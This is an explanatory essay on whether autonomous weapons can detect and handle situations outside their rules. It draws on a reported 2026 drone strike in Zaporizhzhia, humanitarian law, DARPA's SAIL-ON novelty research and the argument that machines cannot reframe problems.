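# Can autonomous weapons recognise and handle situations their rules do not cover?

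## How an autonomous weapon decides, and where its rules end

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. People build the weapon, decide what it will look for, and choose where and when to launch it, but no one looks at the particular object in its path and approves the attack. The weapon's rule set takes the place of that approval. It includes everything that fixes in advance how the weapon will act: conditions written by programmers, recognition models trained on examples, and limits on area, time and type of target. War regularly produces situations that its designers did not foresee, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a machine can recognise such a situation, let alone handle it.

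### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone was a Molniya, a mass-produced Russian fixed-wing aircraft. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, operators directed the drone towards the gas station, and its software then selected a target on the last stretch. The software's makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching a tank, hit a wall and exploded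 near people sheltering below.

Investigators inferred the drone's autonomy largely from its hardware, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), another summary of the newspaper's findings. The Molniyas that struck the city carried video cameras but no antenna through which an operator could have controlled them. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robotics and machine vision that costs a few hundred dollars. The module was unencrypted, so the experts could read its contents. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to hold its course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack.

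This account comes from one side of the war, through Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Reporters photographed the modules in the wreckage of two Molniyas, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the newspaper published no picture of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna and a silent radio band are good evidence that no person was steering at the end, but much weaker evidence of what the software was doing.

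The published findings do not show whether the software detected anything unusual about the building ahead or the people beneath it. The drone may have failed at flying rather than recognition, since a drone can match a propane tank correctly and still hit a wall on the way. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that when drones fly without a link, no one can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. That is slightly too strong, since investigators did recover terrain images and code here. But the makers put both into the drone before launch, and the published accounts mention no log of what the camera recorded in flight or how the software interpreted it.

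### From sensor reading to attack

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defence, told The New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike." Such a decision is a series of calculations, and the main steps are much the same across weapons.

Before launch, people specify an area, a period and the kinds of object that the weapon may attack. After launch, the weapon has to reach the area and keep track of its own position. Its software searches sensor readings, such as camera images, radar echoes, heat or radio emissions, for anything that resembles the target profile, which is the pattern of readings that the weapon treats as a target. If a candidate matches closely enough and lies within the set limits, the weapon attacks. If several candidates match, a further rule ranks them.

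Humanitarian lawyers commonly use the term "target profile". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, used it in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposed a ban on autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people. The term is useful because it distinguishes a target, which is an object or person in the world, from a description of how such a target appears to a sensor. Other objects may fit the same description.

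In an invented example, a recognition model scores every object in view from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a propane tank, and the makers have set the threshold for attack at 0.8. A propane tank scores 0.93, a white water tank 0.84 and a parked van 0.10, so the weapon treats both tanks as targets. If the makers raise the threshold to 0.9, the water tank is no longer a target, but neither is a real propane tank half hidden behind a fence, which scores 0.86. The makers can trade mistaken targets against missed ones by changing the threshold, but they cannot find out who is standing beside a tank that way, because the score measures only resemblance to a propane tank.

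### Two kinds of rule

Anyone who understands the code can read a hand-written condition and work out which cases it covers. For example, a programmer might write a condition that tells the weapon to attack a source of radar signals on certain frequencies, inside a certain area, before six in the evening.

Learned recognition contains no such statement. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* explains in simple terms that developers feed a neural network enough photographs of tanks for it to learn to recognise them. A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers that turns an image into a score. During training, a procedure adjusts the numbers until the scores agree with the labels people gave the photographs. Nobody specifies that a tank has tracks and a turret, so the network's scores may depend on the turret, or on the churned mud around most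 of the tanks in the photographs, and it is hard to tell which by reading the numbers.

People normally finish both kinds of rule before launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz seems to dispute this, describing machine-learning systems as able to adapt in real time and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. That is a fair description of their behaviour, since a model can respond in an unpredicted way to a scene nobody showed it. But unless its makers have built it to go on learning, the model applies the same numbers throughout the flight, and its behaviour varies because the scene varies. Even where learning continues in flight, people have fixed beforehand how it proceeds. The findings from Zaporizhzhia mention stored images and code, but no learning during the flight.

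The rules stay fixed while circumstances change, so a weapon can meet a situation that lies outside them. For a hand-written condition, this can mean that no instruction applies, as when the radar switches off while the weapon is on its way and the programmer made no provision for that. It can also mean that the condition is still met but the reason for it is gone, as when the signals on the listed frequencies now come from a civilian weather station. The second case is more dangerous because every condition is met, so the weapon has no sign of a problem and attacks.

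The boundary is harder to draw for a learned model, because there is no list of cases to consult. The closest equivalent is the range of examples on which the developers trained it. An ordinary recognition network produces a score for any image it receives, and the score does not indicate whether the image was unusual. A network that learned from photographs of tanks in summer will still score a tank under snow, and that score may be high or low for no good reason. An attack can also be a mistake when the object looks familiar and the network identifies it correctly. The network may correctly recognise an old tank on a plinth outside a museum, but the people who chose "tank" as the profile were thinking of tanks that somebody was using to fight.

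According to the Ukrainian account, the Molniya's makers had accounted for the terrain and for certain classes of target. The published findings mention no condition about bystanders. Such a condition may have existed, but if it did not, the rules did not take into account people sheltering under a wall.

### Which weapons count

States have not agreed on a binding definition of an autonomous weapon, but they have a working characterisation, drawn up by a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. The group adopted it on 4 September 2026 as part of a report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states backed the text. A 2024 draft, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments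 on 26 July rolling text* (2024), described a system that "after activation, can select and engage a target". By the end of 2025, the wording in CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) required a system to be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in at any of the three stages. Adding "identify" arguably narrows the class to weapons that do some sorting of what they sense.

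Before the adoption, the group's chair explained how to read the text, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. The test is what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or the purpose it was designed for; the group had considered proposals framed in those terms and did not adopt them. The chair also addressed how far people may narrow down the targets before the weapon stops counting as autonomous. A system remains within the characterisation if personnel have named only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack. The chair distinguished this from cases where personnel have themselves picked out a particular group, such as one enemy formation.

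The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose the gas station but, on the Ukrainian account, left the final aim point to the drone. Propane tanks are a class in the chair's sense, so this is enough to make the Molniya an autonomous weapon. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts it, "The drone operators selected a target category, not a victim." The characterisation remains provisional. Turkey's delegation stated for the record that it is descriptive and leaves later understandings open, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that treaty talks in November ended without a firm commitment.

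With most drones that use machine vision, a person still chooses the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes the Russian Tyuvik, a light attack drone that its developers say can complete a strike autonomously after an operator has chosen the target. The operator has already looked at the object and judged it, so the software only has to keep tracking it. Meduza reports that until recently the Russian and Ukrainian armies had used machine vision at scale only in this final stage.

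A test of capability also covers weapons that navies have used for decades with far less alarm. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-directed gun in service since 1980, has an automatic mode in which it can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a separate order for that shot. The crew can switch the gun off, and it seldom meets a situation its rules don't cover, because very few things over open water approach a warship at the speed of a missile. A drone that searches a city for tanks or other vehicles differs from the Phalanx more in where people use it than in how it decides. It constantly meets situations its rules don't cover, because a city is full of objects that look like targets, and people come and go beside the real ones.

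The Molniya was probably not the first autonomous weapon to kill. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single trial in which ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024, and treats it as unconfirmed. There was no video link, so the killings are inferred from what was found later. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones went to look afterwards and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. If Kokhanovskyy's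 description is accurate, the limit of area was almost the only thing separating soldiers from everybody else, and a villager who had stayed behind would presumably have matched as a target just as well as a soldier.

### What the law asks of an attack

States agree that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, though ThePrint describes binding standards specific to these weapons as virtually non-existent. The law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Commanders who launch an autonomous weapon remain bound by three duties, and any judgement those duties require after launch must already be in the weapon's rules.

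The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry troops and then hands back. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops but not once it has reverted to purely civilian use, and it looks the same throughout. For this reason the ICRC wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, whose status is much less likely to change between launch and impact. A propane tank at a gas station is not military by nature, so whether anyone may attack it depends on its use or location, which a profile of its shape does not include.

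Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An ammunition truck has the same profile on an empty road as outside a crowded market, but a commander might lawfully strike it on the road and not outside the market. There is no agreed scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

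The duty of precautions requires the people who prepare and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees children walking onto a bridge must break off the attack if that is still possible. After a drone with no antenna is launched, only a condition in its software can break off the attack.

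Armed forces add rules of engagement, which are a government's or commander's orders about when and how troops may use force. These may be stricter than the law but never looser. For instance, a commander may forbid fire on any vehicle within 500 metres of a hospital without a senior officer's consent, even where the law would allow the shot. Programmers can quite easily turn the distance into a hand-written condition, but the weapon cannot get consent when it has no link to the officer.

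To handle a situation its rules do not cover, an autonomous weapon would have to detect that the situation is unfamiliar, even when, as with the borrowed bus, the unfamiliar part does not show in the image. It would then have to act well, which might mean only holding fire. Afterwards, somebody would have to be able to answer for what it did, which requires a record of what the weapon sensed and inferred, as well as the code people loaded before launch.

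## What counts as a novel situation

During the Kosovo War in 1999, Serbian forces surprised NATO by using air-defence missiles with radar emission control, which means limiting when a radar transmits to make it harder to find. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) lists this among several novel events that Allied forces had to find solutions to during the campaign. An officer who has studied the campaign would not find a silent radar novel today, but it would still be novel for a weapon whose only instruction is to fly towards a radar signal, even if that officer launched it.

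A situation is novel to a system when it differs from what people built or trained that system for. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (2025) informally defines novelty as "something that is unknown to another thing at a moment in time". The time matters because a system that keeps learning may have a category for the same thing a week later. If a weapon's rules are fixed, something they do not cover stays novel no matter how often the weapon encounters it.

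Much of the vocabulary comes from SAIL-ON, a research programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened in 2019 and has since completed. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". An agent is anything that acts towards a goal, whether a person, a missile crew or a piece of software. As an example of an implicit assumption, a programmer who lists radar frequencies for a weapon to attack may assume, without writing it down, that only military radars use them.

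Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, turn the idea into a test. They take every state of the world that the agent has met so far, measure how much the new state differs from each, and keep the smallest difference. The new state is novel if that smallest difference exceeds a threshold:

min D(w, w′) > δ

Here w′ is the new state, w runs over the earlier ones, D measures dissimilarity and δ is the threshold. Suppose an agent has encountered missiles with ranges of 48, 49 and 50 km, and its designers compare missiles by range alone with a threshold of 3 km. A 51 km missile is not novel because it is 1 km from the nearest known case, but a 60 km missile is novel because it is 10 km away. A missile with a range of 50 km and twice the usual speed has a dissimilarity of zero, because the designers left speed out of D. Designers have to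 decide in advance which differences matter to the task, but Boult and colleagues warn that novel states may affect a task in unpredictable ways.

Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023), in *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. They argue that if novelty were defined relative to the agent, two agents could be compared on the same novelty only if they had the same history. That is a good reason for testers to use their definition. But a commander about to launch a weapon needs to know whether the situation ahead is new to that weapon, so the agent-relative definition is more useful for the commander.

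### Noise, ambiguity, rarity and deception

Several other things can look like novelty, and a weapon that treated them as novel would respond badly. The simplest is sensor noise. A camera pointed at the same empty road for an hour may produce a garbled frame because of a transmission fault. The frame is unlike any before it, but the road has not changed. Boult and colleagues call this faux novelty, and they separate it from real novelty by asking whether the difference lies in the world, in the observation that reaches the agent, or in the agent's failure to match the observation to anything it has stored.

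Ambiguity arises between categories that the system already has. A vehicle half hidden by a barn might score almost equally as a tank and as a tractor, and a clearer view would settle the matter because one of the two answers is right. A clearer view will not help if the vehicle is a type that nobody included in the training, since the system has no correct category for it. Molineaux and colleagues exclude new examples of a known type from their definition of a novel object, so a tank of a familiar model is not novel just because the camera has never recorded that particular tank.

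Rare events need not be novel either. In *AI Autonomy*, Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022) give the example of a chief executive's salary, which is far from everyone else's in the company but surprises nobody. Armed forces likewise expect many rare events and rehearse for them. If programmers have written a condition for the loss of satellite navigation, that loss is a foreseen case, even if it happens once in a thousand flights. Liu and colleagues do count a known thing as novel when it appears where it almost never occurs, such as a deer in a crowded city street. They call this contextual novelty, and use absolute novelty for something the agent has never seen.

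Deception depends on an opponent's intent, so a deceptive situation may or may not be novel. An inflatable missile launcher is novel to a weapon whose makers never considered decoys, but it is a foreseen case for one whose makers added a check for engine heat. Deception is a problem because, while odd-looking scenes occur naturally by accident, a competent enemy tries to make false scenes look normal to the weapon.

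### Scenario Zero

Chadwick and colleagues, most of whom work at US Navy research centres, describe a simulated mission called Scenario Zero. An AI agent controls a fighter jet and has to destroy an enemy ammunition store while evading two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. At first the missiles have a constant range, and the agent completes the mission without losing the jet. The researchers then increase the range beyond what the agent has encountered before. The jet comes within reach of the missiles, which destroy it before it gets to the store.

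The agent does not recognise that anything has changed. It sends another aircraft, loses it in the same way, and keeps sending more. Chadwick and colleagues offer this as an illustration of a weakness and give no count of the losses, so it is not evidence of how often such agents fail. No sensor reading showed the new range, but each loss was information about it, and the agent did not use that information. If, for example, the agent's model put the chance of losing a jet on this route at 5 per cent, one loss could be bad luck. Three in a row would have a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, and would be a strong reason to doubt the model.

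The researchers propose to score each mission as follows.

| | Fail | Abort | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Targets destroyed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Friendly casualties | 1 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Time limit exceeded | Yes | No | No |
| Novelty accurately detected | No | Yes | Yes |
| Novelty accurately characterised | No | Yes | Yes |

A jet that turns back scores higher than one that flies on and is lost, which is sensible and would have stopped the procession of aircraft in Scenario Zero. The scores also determine how much risk the agent takes. An attack with probability p of success has an expected score of p, while an abort always earns 0.5, so an agent that maximises its score will attack whenever it estimates the chance of success at more than one half. If that chance were 60 per cent on every mission, the agent would always attack and would lose about four jets in ten. A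 commander who could not accept those losses would have to set the score for aborting much higher. At 0.9, the agent would attack only if it put the chance of success above 90 per cent.

The last two rows are less convincing because what the agent noticed is inferred from how the mission ended. A jet that evades the longer-range missiles by luck gets the full score for detection, and so does an agent that aborts every mission, whether or not anything is new. The researchers also plan to use a standard measure that counts a trial as correct only if the agent reports a change after it happens and raises no false alarm before.

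Two omissions matter more for a real weapon. The table has no column for a jet that destroys the store and is then shot down, so the scoring rules have the kind of gap they are meant to test for. The rules also count friendly casualties but not civilian ones. One change that Chadwick and colleagues suggest is to put a civilian town near the target, and an agent could bomb that town and still get a perfect score.

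### When a difference does not matter

If an agent's model assumes that missiles fly at most 50 km, a missile that flies 51 km is technically novel. Chadwick and colleagues use this example to illustrate what they call nuisance novelty, a difference that probably doesn't affect the task. They prefer not to study such cases because real missiles vary a little anyway.

Boult and colleagues, who coined the term "nuisance novelty", define it more narrowly, using regret, which is how much worse an action turned out than the best available one. A novelty is a nuisance when the regret in the world differs sharply from the regret as judged from the observations. *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World* (2022) illustrates this with software that labels what people in a video are doing. When somebody dances in a shirt of a colour new to the software, it reports a new activity, although the person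 is only dancing. Boult and colleagues would call the novelty managed if the jet flies on past the 51 km missile and nothing happens, and a nuisance if the jet turns back because of that one kilometre.

A small difference can also be fatal. An agent that has learned to save fuel may plan a route that passes 50.5 km from the launcher, just outside the missile range in its model. A missile with a range of 51 km can reach it there. An agent that leaves a margin of 10 km would be safe even with the wrong range in its model. Boult and colleagues found something similar in a standard simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it. Quite large changes in gravity did not affect the performance of a near-optimal agent, even though its calculations still used the old value. A steady sideways force on the cart reduced its performance because the force changed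 which way the agent should push.

This makes tests harder to design. Chadwick and colleagues suggest drawing new missile ranges at random from three bell curves. The easy one is centred on 50 km with a standard deviation of 2 km, the medium one on 55 km, and the hard one on 60 km. If the agent's existing figure were 50 km, as in their other example, half of the easy draws would be at or below that figure, and about another 19 per cent would exceed it by less than 1 km. An agent could therefore do well on the easy test while detecting very little.

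### Eight levels of novelty

A working group in SAIL-ON sorted novelty into eight levels, according to which part of the world changes. Chadwick and colleagues devised the examples below for Scenario Zero.

| Level | What is new | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Something without goals of its own | A civilian town or an embassy now lies near the target |
| 2. Agents | Something with goals, or one of its properties | The launchers' missiles fly further |
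| 3. Actions | What another agent can do | A fixed launcher becomes mobile, or turns out to be a decoy |
| 4. Relations | A static relationship between things | A launcher stands closer to a site on which nobody may fire |
| 5. Interactions | How things affect one another as they act | A compromised sensor feeds the jet false data |
| 6. Rules | A constraint on everyone | Every side now has a delay between the order to fire and the shot |
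| 7. Goals | What another agent is trying to achieve | Launcher crews stop defending the store and start hunting the jet |
| 8. Events | A change that no agent directly causes | An enemy fighter appears in the middle of the mission |

The programme groups the last three levels as "complex phenomena". Novelty at these levels, or complex novelty, lies in the rules, goals or events that govern a whole situation, so it can change what many familiar things mean at once. If the launcher crews start hunting the jet, their launchers, missiles and radars may all look the same, but a route that was safe because it kept clear of the store is no longer safe.

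The boundaries between levels are loose. Chadwick and colleagues list under "actions" a launcher that becomes mobile, and under "interactions" one that becomes mobile and moves closer to the jet. Their example of an event, an enemy fighter, fits the definition poorly because it presumably has a pilot with a goal. A storm that breaks during the attack would fit better. By 2022 the working group had renamed the sixth level "environments" and included changes such as darkness and wind. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) finds it unclear whether a loaded die in Monopoly belongs to a previously unseen class of object. Molineaux and colleagues report that different research groups applied different standards, so a "level 5" result in one test may not mean the same as a "level 5" result in another.

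The level describes what changed and is not a measure of difficulty. Detection depends on whether the change leaves a trace that the system can sense. An enemy fighter, at level 8, appears on radar almost immediately, whereas a longer missile range, at level 2, leaves no trace until somebody fires. DARPA acknowledged in its call for proposals that the order of the levels might be wrong, and Molineaux and colleagues keep the word "hierarchy" only for historical reasons.

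Experiments with games also suggest that some kinds of novelty are harder to notice than others. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) changed the physics of a version of Angry Birds, in which players fire birds from a slingshot at pigs, and asked 47 people to report when something was new. The players noticed every change in relations, where the slingshot had moved to the other side of the screen, and 96 per cent of changes in the environment, where gravity pulled upwards. They noticed only 90 per cent of changes in actions, because a stronger updraught is invisible until something flies through it. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly-playing agent that detected all the changes in interactions but missed 20 per cent of the hardest changes in relations. Some of those showed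 only if a player did something particular, such as acquiring all the green properties, and the agent did not always do so.

Difficulty also varies within a level. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how the researchers in SAIL-ON added easy, medium and hard versions of each level. A weapon is much more likely to notice a launcher that drives along an open road than one that moves only at night under camouflage, though both are novelties of action.

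### Three ways for the rules to fail

The eight levels do not separate changes that make sensor readings look unusual from changes that leave them looking normal, a distinction that matters at least as much for a weapon as the level does. Some inputs are unfamiliar because they are unlike the training data, such as an image of a vehicle type that did not exist when the developers collected their photographs. Other inputs match a stored pattern perfectly, but the pattern no longer indicates what it used to, as with the bus that an army borrowed and returned. A situation can also fall squarely under a rule that gives the wrong answer, as with the tank on a plinth outside a museum.

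Software that compares readings with training data may detect the unfamiliar input, but in the other two cases there is nothing unfamiliar for it to detect. Boult and colleagues call a change in the world that produces no novel observation "imperceptible novelty", and note that an agent cannot react to it directly. Three difficult examples show how much this matters and how hard the categories are to separate in practice.

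Whether a situation is novel to a weapon depends on what its software looks for. A soldier might see a drone overhead, kneel, push his rifle away and hold a bandage above his head with both hands. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It does not list approved gestures. The drone's makers, however, may have trained it to hold fire for raised empty hands and for a white flag. If its software analyses posture, the kneeling soldier may be far from every training example, and the drone could treat him as an unfamiliar input. If the software looks only for a uniform and a rifle, it finds both and wrongly treats him as an ordinary target.

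The hospital is mainly a case of changed meaning. Fighters move into the building, put a machine gun in an upper window and leave the outside as it was. A weapon with the hospital on its no-strike list will still treat it as protected. That may be a military mistake, but the fighters' presence does not automatically justify an attack. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection only if people use it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian duties, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. Proportionality still applies to any patients inside. The weapon might detect contextual novelty, since gunfire and hospitals are each familiar but gunfire from a hospital is not. The reverse change would be harder to detect. If operators have taken the building off the list and the fighters then leave while the patients stay, the weapon sees a quiet building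 that its rules allow it to attack.

Some situations are hard to classify as novel. Suppose a boy walks along a lane with a length of drainpipe on his shoulder, and the recognition model gives him a score of 0.91 as a person carrying a rocket launcher, above a threshold of 0.8. The boy and the pipe may both be ordinary. A rule could require a second check for scores close to the threshold, but this score would not trigger it. Better recognition would solve this problem, but it would not help if the boy were carrying a real rifle that his father had asked him to bring home. The software would identify the rifle correctly, and a rule to attack armed people would cover the case but still be wrong. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Additional Protocol I requires anyone who doubts whether a person is a civilian to presume that they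 are. Programmers could add a condition that spares anyone below a certain height, but it would also spare short soldiers, fail to protect tall children and depend on a good view of the ground.

So a weapon could have a perfect detector for unfamiliar inputs and still attack the boy. Catching 99 per cent of unfamiliar images would be impressive, but it would not reduce that risk.

### Detecting, characterising, accommodating

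SAIL-ON split the handling of novelty into three tasks: detecting that something is new, characterising what has changed, and accommodating the change by adjusting behaviour. Thai and colleagues give an example from Monopoly. A player with 500 in cash pays a fine to leave jail. The agent's model sets the fine at 50, so the agent predicts that the player will have 450 left. The player actually has 477, and from this mismatch the agent detects that something has changed. To characterise the change, it treats the fine as unknown, tries every value from 1 to 500 and discards those that contradict the observation, which leaves only 23. It then accommodates the change by putting the new value into the model it uses to plan its moves.

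The search succeeds because the designers had already given the agent the idea of a fine, and only the amount was wrong. Characterisation gets harder when there are several possible explanations. Liu and colleagues imagine a robot that greets hotel guests and meets a newcomer it does not recognise. A person with luggage is probably a new guest, so the robot should ask for a name. A person without luggage may be making a delivery, so the robot should do nothing. If the newcomer is an animal, the robot should call a member of staff. The robot would be right to classify all three as new, but that alone is not enough to choose a response.

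A system can manage the first task, detecting novelty, and fail at the rest. Gamage and colleagues tested game-playing programs, one of which detected novelty by watching for a change in how often it completed a level. When gravity pulled upwards, this program correctly reported a change in 44 per cent of trials, but it completed almost none of the altered levels. A falling success rate shows that something is wrong but not what. Similarly, an agent in Scenario Zero that only counted its losses could not tell whether the missiles flew further, there was a third launcher, or the enemy had learned the route, and each would call for a different plan.

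Accommodation can also happen without detection. On one of the Angry Birds levels with an updraught, people only had to adjust their aim slightly, and they did equally well whether or not they noticed the change. Similarly, a jet that always stays far from launchers would survive a longer-range missile without detecting that the range had increased. But a weapon that doesn't detect a change can't report it to the people planning the next mission.

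How fully a weapon must characterise a situation depends on what it can do next. The soldier with the bandage might be surrendering or badly wounded, and the law protects him from attack in both cases, so a weapon that detected something odd would be right to hold fire without knowing which. At the hospital, a weapon might detect the gunfire and correctly characterise it as fighters using the building, but accommodating that lawfully requires somebody to give a warning and wait for an answer. A drone with no link and ten minutes of battery left can't do either.

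## The argument that machines cannot reframe a problem

The Monopoly agent only had to correct one number to deal with the new fine. Critics of autonomous weapons argue that war often requires reframing a problem, which they say is harder and impossible for machines. Reframing means replacing the current description of the problem with another, which changes what counts as relevant and what the options are.

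Soldiers at a checkpoint might see a car racing towards them. If they think it is an attack, they consider its speed and distance, and whether to warn the driver or shoot. Then they hear the horn, see a man waving a towel from the passenger window, and realise that the car is taking a woman in labour to hospital. The car is going as fast as before, but its speed is now a sign of urgency, and the sensible response is to clear the road.

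### Reframing and replanning

*FM 5-0* (2010), a US Army field manual that later doctrine has replaced, treated reframing as a formal part of planning. It defines reframing as "a shift in understanding that leads to a new perspective on the problems" or on how to resolve them. Commanders who reframe discard or heavily revise the hypotheses behind their approach. They usually do so after a major event transforms the situation, a scheduled review shows a problem, or an assessment leads them to doubt their understanding. The manual warns that organisations tend to reframe after a failure but neglect to do so after a success.

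Replanning changes the plan but keeps the description of the problem. Suppose a staff expects a bridge to be standing but prepares an alternative, which the Army calls a branch, in case it is not. If the bridge is down, the column drives to a ford, and the problem is still how to cross the river. Software does this well. Satellite navigation, for example, finds a new route when a driver misses a turning.

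The manual's example of a problem that needed a new description comes from Iraq in 2003. Three American divisions had orders to advance from Kuwait, defeat the Iraqi Army and seize key cities, which was a familiar kind of task. Soon after they had done so, they received new orders to "establish a safe and secure environment" in Baghdad and two provinces. The commanders had to work out what the problem was before they could solve it, because a better plan for defeating an army would not have helped. They learned from an order that their task had changed, whereas the soldiers at the checkpoint have to notice the change themselves.

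A staff can prepare a branch only for an assumption that somebody has stated, and *FM 5-0* warns that an unstated assumption may be more dangerous than a stated one that proves false. A weapon's rule set is like a plan whose branches were all written before launch. Later Army doctrine, in an extract on The Lightning Press' *Army Design Methodology (ADM)*, lists reframing among several activities that have no prescribed set of steps, which makes it hard for a programmer to write the steps down. This doesn't prove that a machine could never learn to reframe, since people can't list the steps by which they recognise a face either, and machines learned to do that from examples.

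Psychologists describe reframing more generally as part of sensemaking, the process of working out what is going on. In Gary Klein's *Data-Frame Theory*, people fit data into a frame, which is an explanatory structure such as a story or a map, and also fit a frame around the data. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (2006), Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman argue that the frame determines what counts as data and that the data can force the frame to change. A contributor to *How Experts Sensemake*, an online discussion of the theory, lists four activities: constructing a frame, questioning it, elaborating it and reframing. At the checkpoint, a soldier who spots the man at the window and counts him as a second attacker is elaborating the frame, while a soldier who wonders why attackers would sound the horn is questioning it.

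A weapon with a fixed target profile can do the equivalent of elaborating, by adding another matching object to its list of targets, but it cannot do the equivalent of questioning. The horn does not affect the score if the weapon has no microphone, and the towel does not affect it if the recognition model learned to ignore towels.

The Army's version of reframing is also a much larger task than a drone would face. *FM 5-0* describes commanders and staffs working together on situations too complex for any one person to understand. A weapon would need to make a smaller change much faster, such as switching its interpretation from "attacker" to "patient" in the seconds before a car arrives.

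### The premises

The argument against autonomous weapons can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

- War produces situations that no rule-writer foresaw.
- Handling some of those situations requires a new description of the problem.
- A machine can choose only among descriptions that its designers or its training supplied.
- So a machine will sometimes apply the wrong description, and may attack when it should not.

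Hardly anyone disputes that war produces unforeseen situations. *FM 5-0* accepts that even the best plans cannot anticipate every event. Suchman (2016), in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, adds that opponents work hard to defeat any assumption about how they will behave. But unforeseen situations are much less of a problem for some weapons than for others. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, points out in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that a Tomahawk cruise missile hits a well-mapped building or bridge more accurately than a pilot does.

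Planners can misidentify even a fixed target. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. Faulty maps and a poor review had led planners to mistake the building for a Yugoslav supply warehouse. The strike hit the coordinates they had chosen, so a more accurate weapon would also have hit the embassy.

Fewer unforeseen situations require reframing than the second premise may suggest. If a missile flies further than expected, an agent can adjust by changing one number. The soldier who kneels and holds up a bandage makes a gesture that the programmers did not list, but he still fits a description they could have supplied, "a person who is out of the fight". The borrowed bus does require reframing, because a weapon that describes it only as a vehicle of a certain shape cannot represent what has changed. A weapon can also avoid some harm without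 any new description by holding fire. Critics have not counted how many unforeseen situations require reframing, so the premise supports the claim that it is sometimes needed, but not that it usually is.

The argument depends most on its third premise, and especially on the word "supplied". If designers give a system 20 yes-or-no features, such as "armed", "moving away" and "near a hospital", the features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and the designers will have looked at very few of these. A system could therefore reach a description that nobody wrote down, just as people make new sentences from old words. But if the designers left out who is using the bus, no combination of the features will express it.

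People also get most of their concepts from others, and a recruit has to learn what a surrender or an ambulance looks like. If "supplied" covers anything people can build from what they were taught, the premise applies to soldiers as well as machines. If it covers only finished descriptions, the premise is true of a drone with a short list of target classes but false of a system that can combine features freely.

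### Arkin's ethical governor

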